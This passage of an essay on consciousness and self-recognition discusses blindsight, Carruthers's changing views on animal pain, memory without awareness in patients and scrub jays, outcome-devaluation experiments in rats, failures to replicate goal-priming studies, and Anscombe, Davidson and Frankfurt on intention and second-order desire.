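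Caution can greatly reduce how often a patient reports seeing something. Suppose that her visual system produces a signal that varies randomly around 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a light raises the average to 1. If she says "I see it" only when the signal exceeds 2.5, she will report the light about 7% of the times it appears. Now suppose the light comes on during one of two intervals and she has to say which. If she picks the interval with the stronger signal, she will be right about 76% of the time. She would look like someone who guesses well about things she cannot see, although the same weak signal produces both results.

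Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this explanation in 1997 on a patient known as GY. Even after they corrected for caution, GY was worse at saying whether a pattern was present than at choosing between two intervals. People with normal sight who looked at faint patterns showed no such gap. The result comes from one patient, but it suggests that caution is not the whole explanation. Matthias Michel and Lau replied to Phillips that patients may have some awareness in the blind area, but that in several cases it is clearly worse than we would expect from their ability to discriminate. If Phillips is right, though, blindsight is another example of experience that the subject fails to recognise, like that of the readers whose minds wandered.

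Cowey and Petra Stoerig found something similar in monkeys in 1995. They tested animals that had lost the striate cortex on one side of the brain. The monkeys could accurately touch a light in the affected half of the visual field, but when they could also press a panel that meant "no light", they pressed it for lights in that half. This suggests that normal vision differs from blindsight in monkeys much as it does in people. The finding is evidence against Carruthers's 1989 suggestion that all animal experience might be like unconscious experience in humans. He could reply that the monkeys were responding to a weak signal, and that neither the weak nor the strong signal was conscious.

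Brain recordings are relevant to the dispute because many higher-order theorists think the second-order representations are in the prefrontal cortex. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, set out to test two other theories of consciousness and published its results in *Nature* in 2025. It recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at faces, objects and letters. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity what category of thing a person was seeing, but not which way it was facing, although the person could see that perfectly well. This counts against any theory on which a prefrontal representation has to contain every detail of an experience, but less against one on which it only has to refer to activity in the visual areas, where the details are. In The Brains Blog's *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*, Carruthers cites an earlier experiment that favors higher-order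 theories. Monkeys' two eyes received different images, so that what they saw alternated, and certain prefrontal cells were active only while a face was the dominant image, although the monkeys did not have to respond. First-order theorists can accept this result, however, because cells that track what a monkey sees need not represent *that* the monkey is seeing it.

### Does suffering count if the sufferer cannot recognise it?

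In 1989 Carruthers thought that an experience is conscious only if the subject can think about it consciously, in thoughts they can also think about. He assumed that dogs, pigs and chickens have no such thoughts, so he concluded that all their pains are unconscious. To show that unconscious pains do not matter morally, he imagined a woman, Mary, who is never conscious of pain in her legs. When someone jabs a pin into her foot, she grimaces, groans and tries to make the person stop, but she sincerely says that she feels nothing. He thought that a doctor who knows about her condition should treat the other victims of an accident first, even if Mary screams the loudest. He thought that animal pain should give way to human interests in the same way, and he called spending money on relieving it "morally objectionable".

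Carruthers also presumed that babies' pains are unconscious. He said we should sympathise with babies anyway, because how we treat them affects the people they will become. Many readers would take this as a sign that his argument is flawed. *Animal Consciousness* notes that much is at stake if it is, because people kill trillions of animals each year, many of them after treatment that would be cruel if the animals feel it as we would. *Peter Carruthers and brute experience* (2004) argues that Carruthers did not defend his premises and shared some of Descartes's assumptions about animals.

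The comparison with Mary is also weaker than it looks. We believe her when she says that her leg does not hurt because she can report pain in her arm. We can't conclude anything from a baby's failure to report a pain, because a baby cannot report anything. Mary has also checked her leg for pain and found none, and a baby or a dog may be unable to make such a check.

Carruthers defended the same conclusion only tentatively in *Animals and conscious experience*, a chapter of his 1992 book *The Animals Issue*, and by 1999 he thought it was probably wrong. He still held that most animals lack conscious experience, but he now argued that the basic kind of psychological harm is a frustrated desire. Some people given morphine say their pain feels exactly as it did before but no longer bothers them, and a masochist may welcome a pain for its own sake. Carruthers concluded from such cases that pain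 is bad because we want it to stop. An animal that is thirsty and believes it is not drinking has a frustrated desire, so it could deserve sympathy even if it has no conscious experience.

If the harm of pain lies in wanting to be rid of a *sensation*, as this account implies, the animal would need a desire about one of its own mental states, and Carruthers thought most animals cannot represent those. His 2004 essay suggests a way around this difficulty by treating pain as a perception of something in the body, much as seeing red is a perception of something on the surface of a tomato. A dog with a thorn in its paw can want what it perceives there to stop, without representing its own perceiving. Carruthers now argued that this could be suffering in the full sense. *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* adds that a lack of phenomenal consciousness would not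 divide animals from us as deeply as people suppose. Carruthers did not conclude that we have duties to animals, however. He also defends a contract theory of morality, on which sympathy for an animal can be appropriate without being obligatory.

In 2019 Carruthers changed his theory again. According to Simon's review of Carruthers's book *Human and Animal Minds*, he now accepted *global workspace theory*, the view that a perception is conscious when working memory sustains it and makes it available to many systems in the brain at once. Animals have some of these systems and lack others, and Carruthers thinks our concept of consciousness doesn't settle how many are enough. To ask whether a monkey has states like *this*, he argues, is to ask what the monkey would judge if it had our dispositions to make such judgments, but a monkey with those dispositions would no longer have a monkey's mind.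 He concluded that there is no fact of the matter about whether monkeys or human infants are conscious. He thinks this makes no moral difference, because we can base our concern on what an animal wants and needs.

Critics have attacked both conclusions. Barcellos, in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, calls the position nihilism. In *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness*, Jonathan Birch argues that Carruthers applies a double standard by treating it as beyond question that consciousness does not come in degrees, while giving up the equally natural idea that a creature is definitely either conscious or not. Simon suggests that "conscious" may refer to a natural kind we have yet to identify, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry. In that case there would be a fact about whether monkeys are conscious, but we would not know it.

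The moral objection is that a frustrated desire matters much less if nobody feels it. Birch's *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals* defends a principle that gives higher priority to interests whose frustration a being consciously experiences. Carruthers's examples from 1999 do not refute this. The patient on morphine and the masochist have the feeling without the desire to be rid of it, so they show that a painful sensation is not enough for harm. To show that the desire is enough by itself, he would need a case of desire without feeling. Mary's is very nearly such a case, and in 1989 he judged that she does not suffer.

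Birch's principle concerns whether a creature feels pain, not whether it can recognise the pain as its own. Until the 1980s surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. In 1987 K. J. S. Anand and his colleagues reported that premature babies who received the painkiller fentanyl during surgery had weaker stress responses and fewer complications afterwards. The trial could not show what the babies felt, but people could take their pain seriously without proof that the babies could think about it. An inability to reflect may even make pain worse, because a baby or a dog cannot tell itself, as an adult in a dentist's chair can, that the pain will soon be over.

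## Can a creature remember without knowing that it remembers?

The adult in the dentist's chair may remember an earlier visit and know that she is remembering it. A dog that trembles at the vet's door has also kept something from an earlier visit, but it may not know that it has. Mivart described this difference in 1889. In true memory, he wrote, "we are conscious our recollection refers to the past". The other kind, which he called "sensuous memory" or "reminiscence", only brings back images, and the creature does not consider where they came from. Mivart thought people were wrong to call this memory, and he believed animals had only this kind.

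It can be hard to tell from behavior whether a creature knows that it remembers. In 1630 Descartes wrote about a man who cries when he hears a galliard, a lively dance, because he has never heard one without suffering some misfortune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he may cry because the music makes him sad without his knowing why, or because he recalls the particular occasions.

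Aquinas, whom Mivart admired, credited animals with more than Mivart did. He gave them a "memorative sense", which retains what an animal has found harmful or useful. According to Aquinas Online's *Memorative Sense*, this sense also lets the animal recognise past experiences "as concretely past". Aquinas thought only human beings could search for a memory by a kind of reasoning. He called this search reminiscence, the word Mivart later used for the lower kind of memory.

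Aquinas's view brings out an ambiguity in Mivart's. Being aware that an event is past is different from being aware that one is remembering it. An entry in a ship's log can describe Tuesday's storm without mentioning the log. Similarly, a dog might have a first-order state that represents a beating as past, without recognizing that it is remembering.

### Tulving's three kinds of awareness

In *Memory and Consciousness* (1985), the Canadian psychologist Endel Tulving matched three kinds of memory with three kinds of awareness.

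| Awareness | What the person is aware of | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anoetic (not knowing) | Only the present situation | Procedural: how to do things | A woman keeps her balance on a bicycle. |
| Noetic (knowing) | Facts about things that may be absent | Semantic: general knowledge | She knows that the bridge on her route gets icy. |
| Autonoetic (self-knowing) | An event as part of her own past | Episodic: particular experiences | She remembers skidding on the bridge last winter. |

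Mivart's sensuous memory does not fit neatly into any of these rows. If an image of ice comes to the woman as she nears the bridge, and she slows down without wondering why, she is using more than a skill, but she is not considering a fact or reliving the skid. Mivart's true memory does not quite match the last row either. The woman may also know that she had measles as a baby, a fact about her own past, without remembering it.

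Tulving described a patient, N.N., who had lost episodic memory after a head injury. N.N. could define words and understood clock time, but he could not say what he had done the day before or what he might do the next day. He told Tulving that his mind was blank when he tried. Tulving also asked healthy people to mark each word they recalled from a list as one they remembered seeing or one they just knew had been there. They found this easy, which suggests that the distinction is real for adults. But the method relies on what people say about their memories, so researchers can't use it with animals that can't talk.

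Tulving considered autonoetic awareness necessary to episodic memory, so on his definition no creature could have an episodic memory without knowing that the event belonged to its own past. De Brigard, in *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, rejects this requirement and doubts that "autonoetic consciousness" is a valid construct. It is more useful here to treat episodic memory and autonoetic awareness as separate, and to ask whether a creature can retain and use information about an event without recognising that it is remembering.

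### The pin and the mirror

In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a woman with severe amnesia who did not recognise the doctors she saw every day. He once hid a pin between his fingers and pricked her as they shook hands. She soon forgot the incident, but the next time he reached for her hand she pulled it away. When he pressed her for a reason, she suggested that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. She never recognised this idea as a memory, and said only that it had crossed her mind.

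Claparède's test was informal and involved one person. Still, the case comes very close to what Mivart meant by sensuous memory, because an idea of the pin came back to the woman, not just a tendency to flinch.

H.M., the best-known amnesic patient, retained a skill. In 1953 a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing part of the temporal lobe on each side of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, a structure important for forming new memories. William Scoville and Brenda Milner described his amnesia in 1957. The case prompted researchers to study the same brain structures in rodents and monkeys, as Postle recounts in *The Hippocampus, Memory, and Consciousness*.

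Milner asked H.M. to trace a star between two printed outlines while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Most people go the wrong way at first because the mirror reverses some of their movements. H.M. practised on three successive days. He began each day with no memory of having tried the task, but by the end he made far fewer errors and was surprised to find it so easy.

Psychologists now distinguish *explicit* tests, in which a person tries to recall or recognise something, from *implicit* tests, which measure only changes in behaviour. Moscovitch, Goshen-Gottstein and Vriezen, in *Memory without Conscious Recollection*, report striking differences between results on the two kinds of test in both amnesic and healthy people. Such results show that experience can guide behaviour without reflective recognition. But H.M. could think about his own mind, as his surprise suggests. He knew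 what remembering was but had no memory of the practice to recognise.

### Can the eyes reveal a memory that a person cannot report?

H.M. learned a movement, and Claparède's patient may have learned only that outstretched hands are dangerous. Remembering how things are arranged is more demanding. In 2000 Jennifer Ryan and her colleagues showed people pictures of scenes, then showed some of the pictures again with a change, such as an object in a new place. Healthy viewers looked more at the altered part of the scene, even when they had apparently not noticed the change. Amnesic patients did not, although their eyes moved differently over scenes they had already seen than over new ones. Ryan and her colleagues concluded that amnesia damages memory for relations.

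Deborah Hannula and Charan Ranganath (2009) taught people pairs of faces and scenes. They showed each person a scene, followed by three faces, and asked which face belonged with the scene. *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems* reports that the more active the hippocampus was while people viewed the scene, the more they looked at the right face, even on trials when they failed to choose it. Amnesic patients tested earlier on the same task did not look at the right face more than the others.

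Hannula and Ranganath thought viewers' eye movements revealed unconscious memories, much as people with blindsight can point to things they deny seeing. But in Science News' *The eyes remember*, the neuroscientists Dharshan Kumaran and Anthony Wagner said it was still open whether viewers were conscious of the right face as they looked at it. A viewer might suspect the right face, look at it for a while and then decide against it.

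Urgolites, Smith and Squire (2018), in *Eye movements support the link between conscious memory and medial temporal lobe function*, argued more broadly against unconscious memory of this kind. They noted that Ryan's evidence came from only 12 healthy people and was significant on one of three measures of eye movement. Three later experiments, with 51, 20 and 20 people, found the effect on all three measures, but only when people were aware of the change. In another study by Smith and Squire, described in Neuroscience News' *New Insight on How Memory Works*, patients and healthy people looked towards a change only when they could answer all three questions about it correctly.

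Urgolites and her colleagues also ran their own experiment. Thirty students looked at 200 scenes and half an hour later had to pick out each one from a set of three similar scenes. They were right 58% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

| Trials | Share of viewing time | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.7% on the chosen scene when it was right | 44.4% on the chosen scene when it was wrong |
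| Those on which students said they were guessing | 42.7% on the chosen scene when it was right | 42.7% on the chosen scene when it was wrong |
| Those on which students chose wrongly | 27.9% on the right scene | 27.7% on the other scene they rejected |

The students' viewing times therefore differed between right and wrong choices, but so did their confidence, and the difference in viewing time disappeared when they thought they were guessing. This difference was also larger in students with more accurate memories (r = 0.70). Urgolites and colleagues concluded that the eye movements reflected conscious memory.

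These results are less decisive than they look. When the students thought they were guessing, they were right only 37% of the time, so they may have had almost no memory of those scenes, conscious or unconscious, for their eye movements to reveal. The task also tested memory for single scenes rather than for which face went with which scene, so it is not a direct test of Hannula and Ranganath's claim.

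Nickel, Henke and Hannula (2015), in *Relational Memory Is Evident in Eye Movement Behavior*, tried to rule out awareness by hiding the reminder. Students learned 168 pairs of scenes and faces. At test, a scene flashed twelve times in six seconds, for 17 milliseconds each time, between patterns of visual noise. Three familiar faces then appeared, and the students had to predict which would go with a scene they were about to see. The researchers told them this was a test of foresight. One of the faces had been paired with the hidden scene for 19 of the students, but none had for the other 20.

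The first group chose the matching face 34.8% of the time, no better than chance. Neither their response times nor where they looked over the whole five seconds showed any sign of memory. But between 1.5 and 2 seconds after the faces appeared, they looked longer at a matching face they had not chosen than at other unchosen faces. The second group showed no such difference.

When the researchers later asked which of two scenes had been in the noise, the first group was right 51.8% of the time, close to chance. The second group was right 57.3% of the time, so some people could evidently make out some of the scenes. The viewing effect remained when the researchers left out everyone who had scored above chance. But it lasted half a second, and an earlier difference went the other way. In the second quarter-second, students looked more at wrong faces they went on to choose than at matching ones.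 I would want a replication before relying on the result.

Nickel and colleagues then repeated each trial with the scene visible. Students who chose wrongly still looked more at the right face than at the other face they had rejected, as Hannula and Ranganath would have predicted. Urgolites and her colleagues found no such difference with their scenes, and nobody has clearly explained why. Ramey (2019) wrote that whether such effects are conscious is "hotly contested".

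More recent work has not settled the question. *Neural Dynamics of Relational Memory Retrieval Across Eye Movements* (2025) notes that people look more at the matching item well before they report it, but specifically when their task is to find it. Hou, Pezanko and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-related Eye Movements Are Predictive of Memory Precision*, found that where people looked predicted how precisely they remembered an object's position. But they analysed objects that people had correctly recognised, so the result is not evidence for or against memory without awareness.

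Both sides accept that some eye movements reflect memory without awareness. When healthy people do not expect a memory test, they explore familiar scenes less than new ones, whether or not they can correctly say which are which. Amnesic patients do the same. Squire's group attributes this to a kind of memory that does not need the hippocampus. The two sides still disagree about whether people can retrieve a *relation* without being aware of it, and the evidence that they can is suggestive but weak.

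### How long ago did the jay store the worms?

California scrub jays hide food and return for it later. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson used this habit to test what the birds remember. *Time in mind* (2026) describes how they let hand-raised jays hide wax worms, which the birds prefer when fresh, and peanuts, which keep. The jays could look for the food either 4 or 124 hours later, at the same time of day in both cases.

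One group of jays had learned that worms go bad during the longer interval, and searched for worms after 4 hours but for peanuts after 124. The other group had only ever recovered fresh worms, and searched for worms both times. The experimenters removed all the food before each test, so the birds could not find it by smell or by disturbed sand. In a later experiment, Clayton and Dickinson had jays store worms on one side of a tray and peanuts on the other, 120 hours apart, in either order, and showed that the birds were not relying on how familiar the tray was.

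The jays must have retained what they had stored, where they had put it and something about how long ago. This information about a particular event is much richer than H.M.'s skill with the mirror. But a jay could use it without representing the storing as an event in its own past. Perhaps the trace left by storing food fades steadily, and the bird learns to dig for worms while the trace is fresh and for peanuts once it has faded. Similarly, someone can tell that milk is old by its sour smell with no idea when she bought it. Even if the jay does represent the event as past, it need not recognise that it is remembering. Clayton and Dickinson called the ability "episodic-like" memory because they knew of no behaviour that would reveal autonoetic awareness in a bird.

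*Dimensions of corvid consciousness* (2025) is more favorable to the idea that the jays consciously recall events. People who do a similar task report full episodic memories, which is some evidence for this, but people might call up such memories even when a simpler kind would be enough. The jays also seem to combine the parts of a memory into a whole, so they can tell apart two events with the same food and place but different times.

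Scrub jays can also use old memories in new ways. In 2003 Clayton and her colleagues let jays store crickets and peanuts in several trays. Only afterwards did the birds discover, from some of the trays, that the crickets had gone bad sooner than expected, and they then looked for peanuts in the remaining trays. A fixed habit would not have produced this change, so the jays probably have flexible memories of what they stored. But they only had to revise their expectations about crickets, not their view of their own memories. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, also emphasise how flexibly the birds use past experience.

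The psychologist Thomas Zentall thinks what-where-when tests measure the wrong thing, because an animal that expects a test may store the answer as a fact or follow a rule. In *Episodic memory in animals?* (2025), he argues that researchers should instead ask an unexpected question about something the animal had no reason to memorise, and reports growing evidence that several species can answer. In one of his experiments, pigeons learned to choose one colour if they had just pecked and another if they had not. Later they pecked, or did not peck, in a different situation where researchers had never tested them on this. When the two colours then appeared unexpectedly, the birds tended to choose correctly.

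That makes it unlikely that the pigeons had stored the answer in advance. But they only had to report what they had done a moment earlier. They needed access to the pecking or some trace of it, but they did not need to know that the trace was a memory.

### When does a memory need recognising?

People often use their memories without recognising them as memories. In 1976 an American judge ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from an earlier song, "He's So Fine". If the judge was right, Harrison remembered the tune well enough to use it but thought he had made it up.

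Telling recollection from imagination would have helped Harrison, but even this does not always require reflection. Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed in 1981 that memories of real events tend to contain more detail about sights, sounds and surroundings, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. A brain could use these differences to separate the two automatically, and act only on memories of real events. A jay that sometimes imagined hiding a worm would need some process of this kind to avoid searching where it had hidden nothing, but it would not need to think of the memory or the imagining as its own.

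Recognising a state as a memory matters once there is doubt about whether it is one. Suppose a man on a train has an image of locking his front door and wonders whether it comes from this morning or an earlier one. He is now asking what kind of state the image is, as well as using it to find out about the door, and he can ask that only if he has some idea of the difference between remembering and imagining. Behaviour that looks like his doubt may have a simpler explanation, since an animal might go back to check a food store whenever its memory trace was weak, without considering whether it remembered. Robert Hampton's work on whether monkeys know when they remember, in which they could decline a memory test, bears on this more directly than any search for food.

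People also need to recognise a memory as a memory to offer it as evidence. A speaker who says "I saw him take the key" rather than "he took the key" gives the listener an extra reason to believe it, because the listener learns how the speaker knows and can ask how good the light was. The thought of a pin made Claparède's patient protect her hand, but she took the thought for a passing idea about what people sometimes do, so she could not offer it as evidence that Claparède had pricked her.

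## Can a creature pursue a goal without knowing that it pursues one?

Claparède's patient could give only a vague reason for pulling her hand away to avoid a pin. Aquinas thought that animals understand even less of what they are pursuing. In the part of his *Summa Theologiae* that New Advent publishes in English as *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*, he asked whether animals act voluntarily. He held that an act is voluntary if it comes from within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of its end, meaning what the act is for. In the physics of his day, a stone falls because of something within it, but it has no knowledge of where it is going, so its fall is not voluntary. A lion that sees a stag and chases it knows its end, so its act is voluntary in a way.

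Aquinas distinguished two ways of knowing an end. A creature with imperfect knowledge only apprehends the thing that is its end. A creature with perfect knowledge also knows the thing "under the aspect of end" and how the means relate to it. Aquinas thought animals have only imperfect knowledge, through their senses and a natural power of judging what is useful or harmful. They therefore move towards the end at once, whereas a person can deliberate about it and may decide not to pursue it.

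On this account, the lion senses a relation without apprehending it. It runs when running will bring it to the stag, and perhaps not when a ravine lies between them, so its behaviour depends on how the act relates to the end. But it thinks only of the stag, not of running as a way to get it.

Aquinas's perfect knowledge combines two separable abilities. One is apprehending the relation between an act and its result, as when someone sees that running is a means of catching a stag. The other is recognising a state of one's own, as when she recognises the stag as what *she* is after. A woman watching a stranger fishing can understand what the bait is for without wanting a trout herself.

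It therefore helps to separate four conditions.

| Condition | What explains the behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Merely reaching an outcome | A process in which nothing represents the outcome | A stone rolls to the bottom of a hill. |
| Habit | A situation triggers a response that has brought rewards there before | A woman flicks the switch in her hall, although the bulb went a week ago. |
| Action guided by a represented outcome | The agent wants an outcome and represents what will bring it about | She can no longer see her book, so she gets up to turn on a lamp. |
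| Recognising the outcome as one's own goal | The agent also represents that she is pursuing it | She thinks that she wants to finish the book tonight, and wonders whether it is worth losing sleep over. |

An observer may find it hard to tell a habit from an action guided by its outcome, because both can involve the same movement, such as flicking a switch.

### Rats that lose their taste for sugar

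Psychologists can tell them apart by changing how much the agent wants the outcome, a method called *outcome devaluation*. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported using it with hungry rats. The experiment had three steps:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Each earned 50 pellets at one per press, and then another 50 at an average of one for every nine presses.
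2. The experimenters repeatedly let some of the rats eat pellets and then made them ill with an injection of lithium chloride, until they ate fewer. The other rats had the same pellets and the same illness, but at separate times.
3. All the rats could then press the lever again, but no pellets came.

The rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the others. Withholding the pellets during the test was essential, because otherwise the rats could have learned that pressing now led to something unpleasant. In their experience, pressing had always led to good food, so a rat acting from habit should have kept pressing. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that pressing brought pellets, and that the pellets were now disgusting. Even these rats did not stop pressing completely, and Dickinson suspected that the remaining presses were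 habitual.

The following year, Adams showed that longer training can turn the same behaviour into a habit. Nelson (2006) describes several versions of the experiment in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*.

| Training before the pellets became disgusting | Did the rats then press less, with no pellets coming? |
|---|---|
| 100 pellets, one per press | Yes |
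| 500 pellets, one per press | No |
| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over 2 days | Yes |
| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over 10 days | No |

The rats that had earned 500 pellets pressed less as soon as pellets started to arrive again, which shows that they did dislike them. They apparently didn't use this dislike to decide whether to press. The third row shows that repeating a movement 500 times is not enough to make it a habit. Long training does not always make an action a habit either. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats that had learned several actions for more than one kind of food stayed sensitive to the value of the food.

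A habit can also be quite selective. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with two levers kept choosing whichever lever a signal indicated even after their food had become repellent, and pressed less only when the food was delivered. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters can also mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. If people still rather like a reward that was supposed to have lost its value, they have good reason to keep working for it.

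### What the rat has to know

Unlike Aquinas's lion, which could see the stag, Adams and Dickinson's rats had no pellet present during the test, so they must have represented one from memory. But they may not have apprehended the relation between pressing and pellets. The thought of pressing might simply have called up the thought of a pellet, and the disgust that followed might have held them back.

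The rats also did not need to represent their own wanting, because they only had to learn about levers, pellets and the taste of pellets. After the illness, a rat that could only find the pellets disgusting would press less often, just like a rat that could think "I used to want these". Outcome devaluation can therefore distinguish action guided by an outcome from habit, but it cannot show that an animal recognises the outcome as its goal.

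Later work makes the rats' lack of foresight about their own tastes more striking. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press a lever for sugar solution and then made them ill once. The rats kept pressing as before unless they tasted the solution again before the test. Rescorla, however, found that rats could press less without tasting it again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suggested that the difference depends on how close the action is to the reward. They trained 16 rats to perform two actions in a row, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Those made ill straight after the sugar performed the second action less the next day, but not the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the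 first action less.

Similarly, a woman who was ill after eating oysters may order them again and find at the first mouthful that she can't bear them. She may then reflect that she no longer likes them. The rat needs to discover only that the sugar is nasty, which for the rat is a fact about the sugar.

Even the claim that rats act on beliefs and desires goes a little beyond the results. When Heyes and Dickinson proposed criteria for such claims in 1990, they stressed the criteria's practical usefulness rather than their logical force. Researchers can always protect a claim about what an animal believes by changing their assumptions about what else it believes or wants.

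### Can people pursue goals without noticing?

People can usually say what they are trying to do, so a person who pursued a goal but could not report it would be better evidence of unknowing pursuit than a rat's behaviour. In 2001 John Bargh and his colleagues reported that they had produced such goals in the laboratory. They asked 78 people to find listed words in a grid of letters. Some lists included words about achievement, such as "win", "compete" and "succeed", while others had neutral words such as "ranch" and "carpet". The achievement group then found more words in later puzzles, by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. In another experiment, a five-minute delay more than doubled the effect. Bargh's team took this as a sign that the words had activated an unconscious goal, because a goal tends to grow stronger until a person attains it, whereas the effect of merely reading a word should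 fade.

In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated both experiments and made sure the experimenter did not know which words each person had seen. They had to make new puzzles because the originals no longer existed.

| | People | Words found after achievement words | Words found after neutral words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 98 | 17.8 | 19.4 |
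| Five-minute delay | 66 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

If the effect were as large as Bargh's team had reported, the first attempt would have had a 93% chance of detecting it, and the second an 80% chance. Neither could have reliably detected a much smaller effect. Bargh suggested that the experimenter's absence from the room might have mattered. Harris and her colleagues pointed out that other researchers had reported similar effects over the internet, with no experimenter present.

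The wider evidence is mixed. David Shanks and his colleagues ran nine experiments with 475 people and could not reproduce a related finding, that thinking about professors improves people's scores on a quiz. In 2016 Evan Weingarten and his colleagues pooled 133 studies in which people saw words in passing, and found that the words changed behaviour by an average of about a third of a standard deviation. That average may be too high, because journals have published successes more readily than failures. Some researchers still treat unconscious goal pursuit as established. *Enhancing human strength via neural modulation* (2025), for example, lists it among the ways to make muscles exert more force.

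Even a reliable effect of this kind would not quite show that people can pursue a goal without knowing it. Bargh's participants knew they were trying to find words, because the experimenters had asked them to. At most, they did not know why they were trying so hard. *Unconscious Motives and Actions* adds that the achievement words might have brought better search strategies to mind or made people consciously want to do well. The grip-strength experiment in *Maximal Voluntary Force Strengthened by the Enhancement of Motor System State* has the same limitation. It used barely visible words such as "exert", but everyone was already squeezing as hard as possible because they had been asked to.

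Ordinary life offers better candidates for goals pursued unknowingly. Suppose a man keeps finding reasons to go into the office on Tuesdays, and doesn't realise that a certain colleague is there on Tuesdays until a friend teases him about it. If she switches to Thursdays and he starts finding reasons to go in on Thursdays instead, seeing her was probably his goal all along. Adams and Dickinson reasoned similarly about their rats. In real cases it is hard to be certain, because a man like this may have known his goal and been too embarrassed to admit it.

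### Anscombe's question and Davidson's carbon copies

Some philosophers would say that the man did not go to the office *intentionally* to see his colleague. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer, "I was not aware I was doing that." For example, someone who knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that the plank belongs to Smith, is sawing intentionally but is not intentionally sawing Smith's plank.

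Anscombe thought that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves. She imagined a man going round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has made a mistake in what he did and puts something back. Anscombe called the shopper's kind of knowledge practical knowledge, because it guides the action instead of recording it.

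The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a counterexample. A man writes heavily on a pad, hoping to make ten legible carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is pressing hard enough for the tenth. If the tenth copy is legible, he surely made ten copies intentionally, though he did not know he was doing so.

The philosopher Kieran Setiya holds that people who act intentionally must believe that they are acting for a reason, and that this belief helps motivate them to act. *Setiya on intentional action* (2009) describes how Davidson's example of a man making ten carbon copies complicates this requirement. Setiya responds by requiring only that the copier know about something he is doing as a means to the copies, such as pressing hard. Michael Thompson, another of Anscombe's defenders, points out that a person can be making ten copies before he has succeeded, just as someone can be crossing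 a road before reaching the other side. If the copier can check the bottom sheet and go over the faint letters, he may well know that he is making ten copies. If he has only one try, his success looks more like luck, and it is less clear that he makes the tenth copy intentionally.

Davidson's example is a good objection to the idea that we must know we are succeeding. But the copier knows what he is trying to do, so he is not an example of someone pursuing a goal without recognising it. The man with the Tuesday habit is such an example. By Anscombe's test, his visits were not intentional under that description, but they were not accidental either, because his goal shaped his plans before he could have given it as his reason.

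Anscombe did not think that a creature must be able to answer her question aloud to have an intention. She thought it natural to say that a cat crouches and slinks along *in order to* catch a bird, even though the cat can't express any intention. Her account of practical knowledge is therefore best read as describing how human beings act when they can say what they are doing, and it gives no reason to deny that cats have goals.

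### Wanting to want something else

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people, unlike other animals, can form desires about their own desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he called a desire to do or have something a *first-order desire*, and a desire to have or lack some desire a *second-order desire*. He gave the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug in order to understand them. The doctor has no wish to take the drug, and does not want the craving to lead to taking it.

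The most important case for Frankfurt was wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves us to act. He called this a *second-order volition*, and he called a creature that has no such volitions a *wanton*. He illustrated the difference with two addicts who both crave a drug and want to stay off it. One wants to act on the desire to stay off the drug, and he feels overpowered when he gives in. The other, a wanton, does not care which desire he acts on, though he may be frustrated either way because he cannot satisfy both.

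Frankfurt allowed that a wanton could still reason well about how to get what it wants. He counted all nonhuman animals and all very young children as wantons. A wanton has no concern about whether its desires are good ones to act on. It may be free to do what it wants, but it lacks what Frankfurt called freedom of the will, the ability to act on the desires one wants to act on. He thought that a wanton lacks this only "by default", because there is no desire that it wants to act on. Christine Korsgaard's account of reasons also begins from the ability to step back from a desire.

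A second-order desire, such as wanting to be rid of a craving, requires reflective recognition, because one must represent the craving as one's own. But behaviour that looks like managing one's desires does not always require a second-order desire. In 1972 Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered pigeons a choice between a little food at once and twice as much after four seconds. The pigeons nearly always took the smaller amount. When they could choose well in advance, they often pecked a key that would leave them only the larger, later reward. An alcoholic who avoids walking past a bar does something similar. But the pigeons may only have preferred more food to less when both were delayed, without knowing that they would be tempted later.

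Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires, and that Frankfurt had not explained why they should count as more the person's own than any others. Someone might not care which of her second-order desires prevails, just as the wanton does not care which of his first-order desires does. Watson thought that people identify with what they value, and that they usually ask what is worth doing rather than which desire to have. A mother who resists the urge to shout at her child may be thinking only that the child is frightened, and not about her urge. If Watson is right, second-order desires matter less to self-control than Frankfurt supposed. A person still needs to recognise a desire as her own if she wants to work on it directly, as a smoker does when she asks her doctor for something to reduce her cravings.

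### Must a good person think of duty?

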